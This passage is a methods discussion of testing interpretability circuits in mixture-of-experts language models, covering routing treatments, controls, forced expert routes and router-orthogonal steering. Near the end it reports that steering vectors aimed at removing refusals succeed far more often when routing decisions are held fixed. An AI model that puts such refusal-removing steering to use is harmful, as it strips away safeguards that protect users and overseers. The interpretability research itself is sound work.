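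Results from dense models are encouraging at short range. When Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time, a feature's influence in the graph predicted the change in the model's output better than its direct edge to the output did. Influence includes multi-step paths, which account for much of what the graph adds. The rank correlation between influence and the effect on later features was 0.72 when patches covered a feature's own layer and the next two.

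However, the original and local replacement models agree less in layers further from a perturbation. The normalized squared error was already about 0.4 one layer later, and over further layers the responses diverged more in size than in direction. A graph of a dense model, which has no router, can therefore mispredict effects many layers away, so a test on an expert model has to separate such errors from those that routing causes.

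Two of their choices would need more care in an expert model. They picked the patch range that suppressed the answer most for each group of features, and they often pushed features well past zero. In the acronym example, reversing the sign of a "say _A" feature barely changed the answer, but setting it to −5 times its original value changed it more. With a top-k router, a stronger push is more likely to make later layers switch experts. It makes sense to fix the range and strengths before looking at the results, or to report the results for every range and strength tried.

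### Adapting the test to expert layers

Holding an expert layer's output at a preset value also disables its router, so patching a long range of layers hides any change in which experts the routers in that range would select. A graph of neurons avoids most of this problem because each neuron writes at a single layer. The researcher can change its contribution there and leave all later routers free to select different experts.

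A target neuron may belong to an expert that no longer runs after the intervention. Comparing activations alone would then be misleading, because the neuron has none. A better measure is the neuron's activation times its expert's gate weight, counted as zero when the router skips the expert. Newly selected experts need a separate log entry because they add to the output but have no nodes in the graph.

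Attention patterns should stay frozen in all three routing treatments so that differences between treatments come from the routers rather than from attention. A fourth run with nothing frozen shows what the intervention does to the model in ordinary use.

Varying the strength of the intervention helps locate a switch. The feature in the earlier example raises the first and third scores by 0.2 each and expert 1's contribution by 0.1. Applying only part of that change has the following effects on the logit.

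| Share of the change applied | Fixed gate | Fixed selection | Free routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +0.029 | +0.061 | +0.061 |
| 60% | +0.044 | +0.091 | −0.666 |
| 100% | +0.073 | +0.152 | −0.636 |

Expert 3 replaces expert 2 at 50% of full strength. Below 50%, the graph's fixed-gate prediction has the right sign but is only about half the size of the actual effect, because it omits the gate weights. Above 50%, the prediction has the wrong sign. A researcher who tested only at full strength would see the wrong sign but miss that the circuit describes smaller changes reasonably well.

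For every layer and token, the log should record which experts left and entered, their gate weights, and the selection margins before and after. One switch can cause others further on, so a plain list doesn't show which of them mattered. To find out, the researcher can start from fixed selection and release the routers one layer at a time, from the first to the last. Let $F_m$ be the intervention's effect when the routers up to layer $m$ choose freely and later ones replay their original sets. In a model with $L$ expert layers,

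$$F_{\text{free}} - F_{\text{fixed}} = \sum_{m=1}^{L} (F_m - F_{m-1}), \qquad F_0 = F_{\text{fixed}}, \quad F_L = F_{\text{free}}$$

Each term is the extra effect of letting one more layer reselect its experts, given the choices already made. The terms add up exactly to the total effect, but releasing the layers in another order could give the terms different values.

### Reading the results

The table assumes that the prediction comes from a fixed-gate graph and that the effects are larger than the variation between unmodified runs.

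| Where the graph's prediction holds | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| Under none of the treatments | The graph misdescribes even the experts that ran, or the change is too large for a linear prediction |
| Only under fixed gate | Changes in the gate weights matter, and the graph omits them |
| Under fixed gate and fixed selection, but not free routing | Later layers switch to experts whose effect the graph does not describe |
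| Under all three, with no switches | The circuit predicts changes of this size, but larger ones could still cause a switch |
| Under all three, despite switches | The new experts have similar effects, or several switches cancel |

Later switches caused most of the error in the gradient predictions that Xu and colleagues tested. If a prediction holds only under free routing, the match is probably a coincidence, since a fixed-gate graph cannot predict the effect of a switch.

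Success with replayed routes also becomes less informative as the intervention grows. Replay keeps sending a token to its original experts even when its vector has changed enough that the router would choose others. Those experts then receive unusual inputs, and their outputs may have little to do with the model's ordinary behavior. The router's recomputed scores are a rough guide to how unusual the inputs are. If the layer selects eight experts, a replayed expert that now ranks ninth is probably receiving inputs close to its usual ones, but one that ranks sixtieth may not be.

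### What to compare the intervention with

A large effect is weak evidence for a circuit if random interventions of the same size have as large an effect. The simplest control is a random vector of the same length as the change to the feature. This control may be too weak in a mixture-of-experts model. The scores of a router with eight experts depend on at most eight directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, so a random vector usually has little effect on them, whereas a real feature may align strongly with one of those directions. The feature could then have a larger effect just because it disturbed the routing more. A second control should match the length and also either the change in router scores or the number of expert switches.

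Yoon and colleagues created alternative routes for a token by adding random noise to the scores of the 32 highest-scoring experts and selecting the top $k$ again. They then recomputed the gate weights and ran the rest of the model. Applied to a circuit, this procedure would show how much an arbitrary but plausible switch of experts at the same layer and token changes the output. If the effect of the switch caused by the intervention falls well within the range of those changes, it may provide little evidence about the circuit.

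Their results also show that the choice of experts hardly matters on tokens where the sampled alternatives are confident. Fixed and free routing will often give similar probabilities on those tokens even if the circuit is wrong about routing, so the least confident tokens make a more demanding test. On the least confident tokens in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the best route's advantage over the original grew from 11.4 percentage points in the first layer to 12.8 in a middle layer and 20.4 in the last. In the last layers of GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE, the advantage ranged from 11.8 to 24.9 points.

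On these uncertain tokens in Qwen3's last layer, the router's original route was the best of the 33 routes 0.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% expected by chance. But it was among the best ten 36.7% of the time, slightly above the 30.3% expected by chance. The original route seems to be middling at these tokens, so switching to another could plausibly help or hurt.

Even when an intervention has a larger effect than a random control, the effect may not depend on what the graph represents. Du and colleagues tested this in nine mixture-of-experts models that judged whether a step in a written solution was correct. They replaced the router scores for one solution with scores recorded from another, then let the model select experts by its usual rule. They measured a margin that is positive when the model favors the verdict "incorrect".

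One experiment used 290 pairs of solutions, one correct and one with an error. Swapping the router scores between the two solutions at every routed layer moved the margins toward the other solution's label in all nine models, and by more than random replacements of the same length did. Simple probes could also read correctness from the router scores in eight of the models. These results might suggest that the model uses routing to determine whether a step is correct.

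But the same movement can occur if the exchange only lowers the model's confidence. Suppose the margin is −1 for the correct solution and +1 for the erroneous one, and any substituted routing moves both to 0. Each margin has moved one unit toward the other solution's label, even though the source of the routing made no difference. To rule this out, Du and colleagues kept the evaluated solution the same and compared the effects of routing from correct and erroneous steps of another problem. They found no clear difference in any of the nine models when they replaced the routing in one layer, and a clear difference in only one model when they replaced it in all routed layers.

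The same comparison did detect a difference in eight models when the residual stream was replaced at one layer, so the measure was sensitive enough to find such effects. But replacing the residual stream changes far more of the computation than replacing the routing does, so its larger effect doesn't make routing unimportant. The lesson for circuit tests is to include a control with the wrong content. To test a graph in which a feature for a particular city selects an expert, for example, the researcher should also insert a comparable feature for another city.

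### Forcing a route

A graph with margin nodes may indicate that a feature affects the answer by selecting a particular expert. One test is to remove the feature and force that expert to run anyway. If the feature does work this way, forcing the expert should restore part of the lost effect. *What MoE Routing Controls*, by Athmaram, Rao and Ma, shows what forcing can do and why researchers need to consider the gate weight.

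In one experiment, researchers ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on words or symbols with a shared role and noted which expert most often ranked first in each layer. These experts formed the target path. During generation, the researchers added 8 to the target expert's router score in each chosen layer and let the router select the other seven experts. For comparison, they gave the same boost to a random expert in each layer.

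The clearest result came from the colon, which can introduce a variable's type in Python code or separate hours from minutes in a clock time. Forcing a code colon onto the clock-time path in layers 8 to 39 raised the share of digits in the following text from 0.087 to 0.792. With the random path, the share was 0.018. The clock-time share is 44 times the random-path share and about nine times the unmodified model's. The second comparison is fairer because the random path itself suppressed digits.

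Paths for topics had a weaker effect. Athmaram and colleagues built a religion path from Chinese words and forced it in layers 16 to 31 on 60 neutral English prompts. The probability of English religion words rose to 7.1 times its value under the random path, or 12.4 times for words on a separate list. Because the languages differed, the model was unlikely to be just repeating the words used to build the path. Even so, the probability reached only 0.0083, compared with 0.0029 for the unmodified model in a similar experiment.

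Forcing a path for money raised the probability of money words to 3.6 times its value under the random path, but the generated text hardly changed. Money words stayed near 1% of the text, no higher than under the random path. Digits may behave differently from money words because each digit makes another more likely. Forcing the clock-time path for only the first four tokens still raised the digit share over 12 tokens to 0.60. An attribution graph explains one next-token prediction, so its test should begin with that token's probability and treat any effect on longer text as a separate claim.

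The forced experts also had far more weight than usual. In these experiments, an expert that naturally ranked first had a gate weight of about 0.42, and the boost raised this to about 0.96. To separate the effect of which experts were chosen from the effect of their weight, Athmaram and colleagues forced the religion experts at lower weights. At a weight of 0.42, the probability of religion words was 3.45 times that of the unmodified model, with a 95% interval from 1.44 to 9.82. At 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the probability was 0.95 times that of the unmodified model. Random experts didn't raise the probability at any weight.

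The model rescaled these settings afterward, which raised the actual weights from 0.42 to 0.55 and from 0.125 to 0.27. The positive result therefore came at a weight of 0.55, which is higher than a typical first-ranked expert gets and more than twice the average top weight that Zhuo and colleagues found in layer 30 of the same model, on different text. The religion experts may have little effect at the weights they usually get, although the interval at the lower setting, 0.49 to 1.81, does not rule out a moderate one.

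The choice of expert still matters. At full strength, the religion experts raised the probability of religion words 3.7 times as much as experts that the router selects equally often, and 6.6 times as much as experts with outputs of similar length. On the separate word list, they raised it only 1.5 times as much as the experts with outputs of similar length.

Forcing can mislead in a model that doesn't rescale its gate weights, such as OLMoE. In OLMoE, the boost raised the total weight of the selected experts from about 0.4 to 0.98, and the clock-time path had no effect on the digit share. With the total held at its original value, the same path raised the share from 0.043 to 0.281, but only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time.

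Copying the original expert set and gate weights is a better way to test a circuit than adding a large bias, because it restores the expert to the weight it had when the researcher traced the graph. A successful result shows only that the expert can produce the effect, so removal tests are needed to find out whether the effect depends on it.

### Steering in directions the router does not read

Another approach is to change the input to the experts without changing the router's scores. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, do this for steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to push its behavior in some direction. A linear router reads only the directions spanned by its rows of weights. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions, the part of a steering vector $u$ that the router can't read is

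$$u_{\perp} = (I - QQ^{\top})\,u$$

Adding $u_{\perp}$ to the router's input leaves every score at that layer unchanged, so the selected set and gate weights also stay the same, but the experts receive a different vector. This is a fixed-gate intervention at one layer, without any replay.

The same split could help test a circuit. The researcher would add the part of a feature's vector that doesn't affect the router's scores, then the part that does, and compare the effects. The second part also changes the experts' input, so adding it doesn't completely isolate the effect of routing.

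Later routers do not necessarily stay put. The change passes through nonlinear layers, which can turn it into directions that later routers do read. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a correction at selected later layers. Let $h^0$ be the router's input in an unsteered run on the same text and $h'$ its input in the steered run. The correction replaces $h'$ with

$$\tilde h = h^0 + (I - QQ^{\top})(h' - h^0)$$

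where $Q$ belongs to the later layer's router. This forces the scores there back to their original values.

They measured the drift in Mixtral-8x7B as the cosine distance between router scores in the steered and unsteered runs. This distance is zero when the two lists of scores point in the same direction. With ordinary steering, it grew from 0.038 in layer 17 to 0.119 in layer 27. With the projection and the correction, it stayed below 0.00001 in most of the last 16 layers and never exceeded 0.004.

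These tiny distances mostly confirm that the correction works as designed. The comparison doesn't include a run with the projection alone, which would show whether later routing stays the same without the correction.

Cosine distance also doesn't show whether the router selected different experts, so a circuit test should log the selected experts. In the three-expert layer, changing the scores from 2, 1 and 0.9 to 2, 0.94 and 0.96 replaces expert 2 with expert 3, but the distance is only 0.0006. Adding 1 to all three original scores changes neither the selection nor the gate weights, yet the distance is 0.012.

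Still, the steering results suggest that a feature with a strong effect on the original experts can appear ineffective when the routing is free to change. On Mixtral, four existing methods for steering the model away from refusals succeeded 9.5% of the time on average, but 51.8% of the time when Zhang and colleagues kept the routing decisions of the unsteered run. Across six models, the projection and correction together raised the success rate of the team's own steering vector from 14.6% to 53.3%.

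The interventions had side effects even with the routes fixed. In the steering experiments, average accuracy on a sample of the MMLU knowledge test fell from 77.8% to 67.8%. When Zhang and colleagues used the method to edit single facts, the share of related facts that the model still preferred fell from 85.0% to 22.9%. A circuit test should therefore also measure outputs that the graph predicts will not change.

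### What to report

A reader should be able to tell which treatment produced each result and how far the circuit holds. For that, a report of a traced circuit needs to state:

- the model, prompts, numerical format and batch size, and how many selections changed between unmodified runs;
- the kind of nodes in the graph, what the researcher held fixed while tracing it, and how the backward pass treated gate weights;
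- the location and strength of each intervention, whether the researcher chose them in advance, and whether attention stayed frozen;
- the predicted effect and the measured effect under fixed gate, fixed selection and free routing, with signs;
- the layers and tokens where selections changed, the margins there, and the smallest intervention that caused a switch;
- the results of the random and wrong-content controls, and what each control matched;
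- how many of the tested predictions failed, including those on prompts left out of the worked examples.
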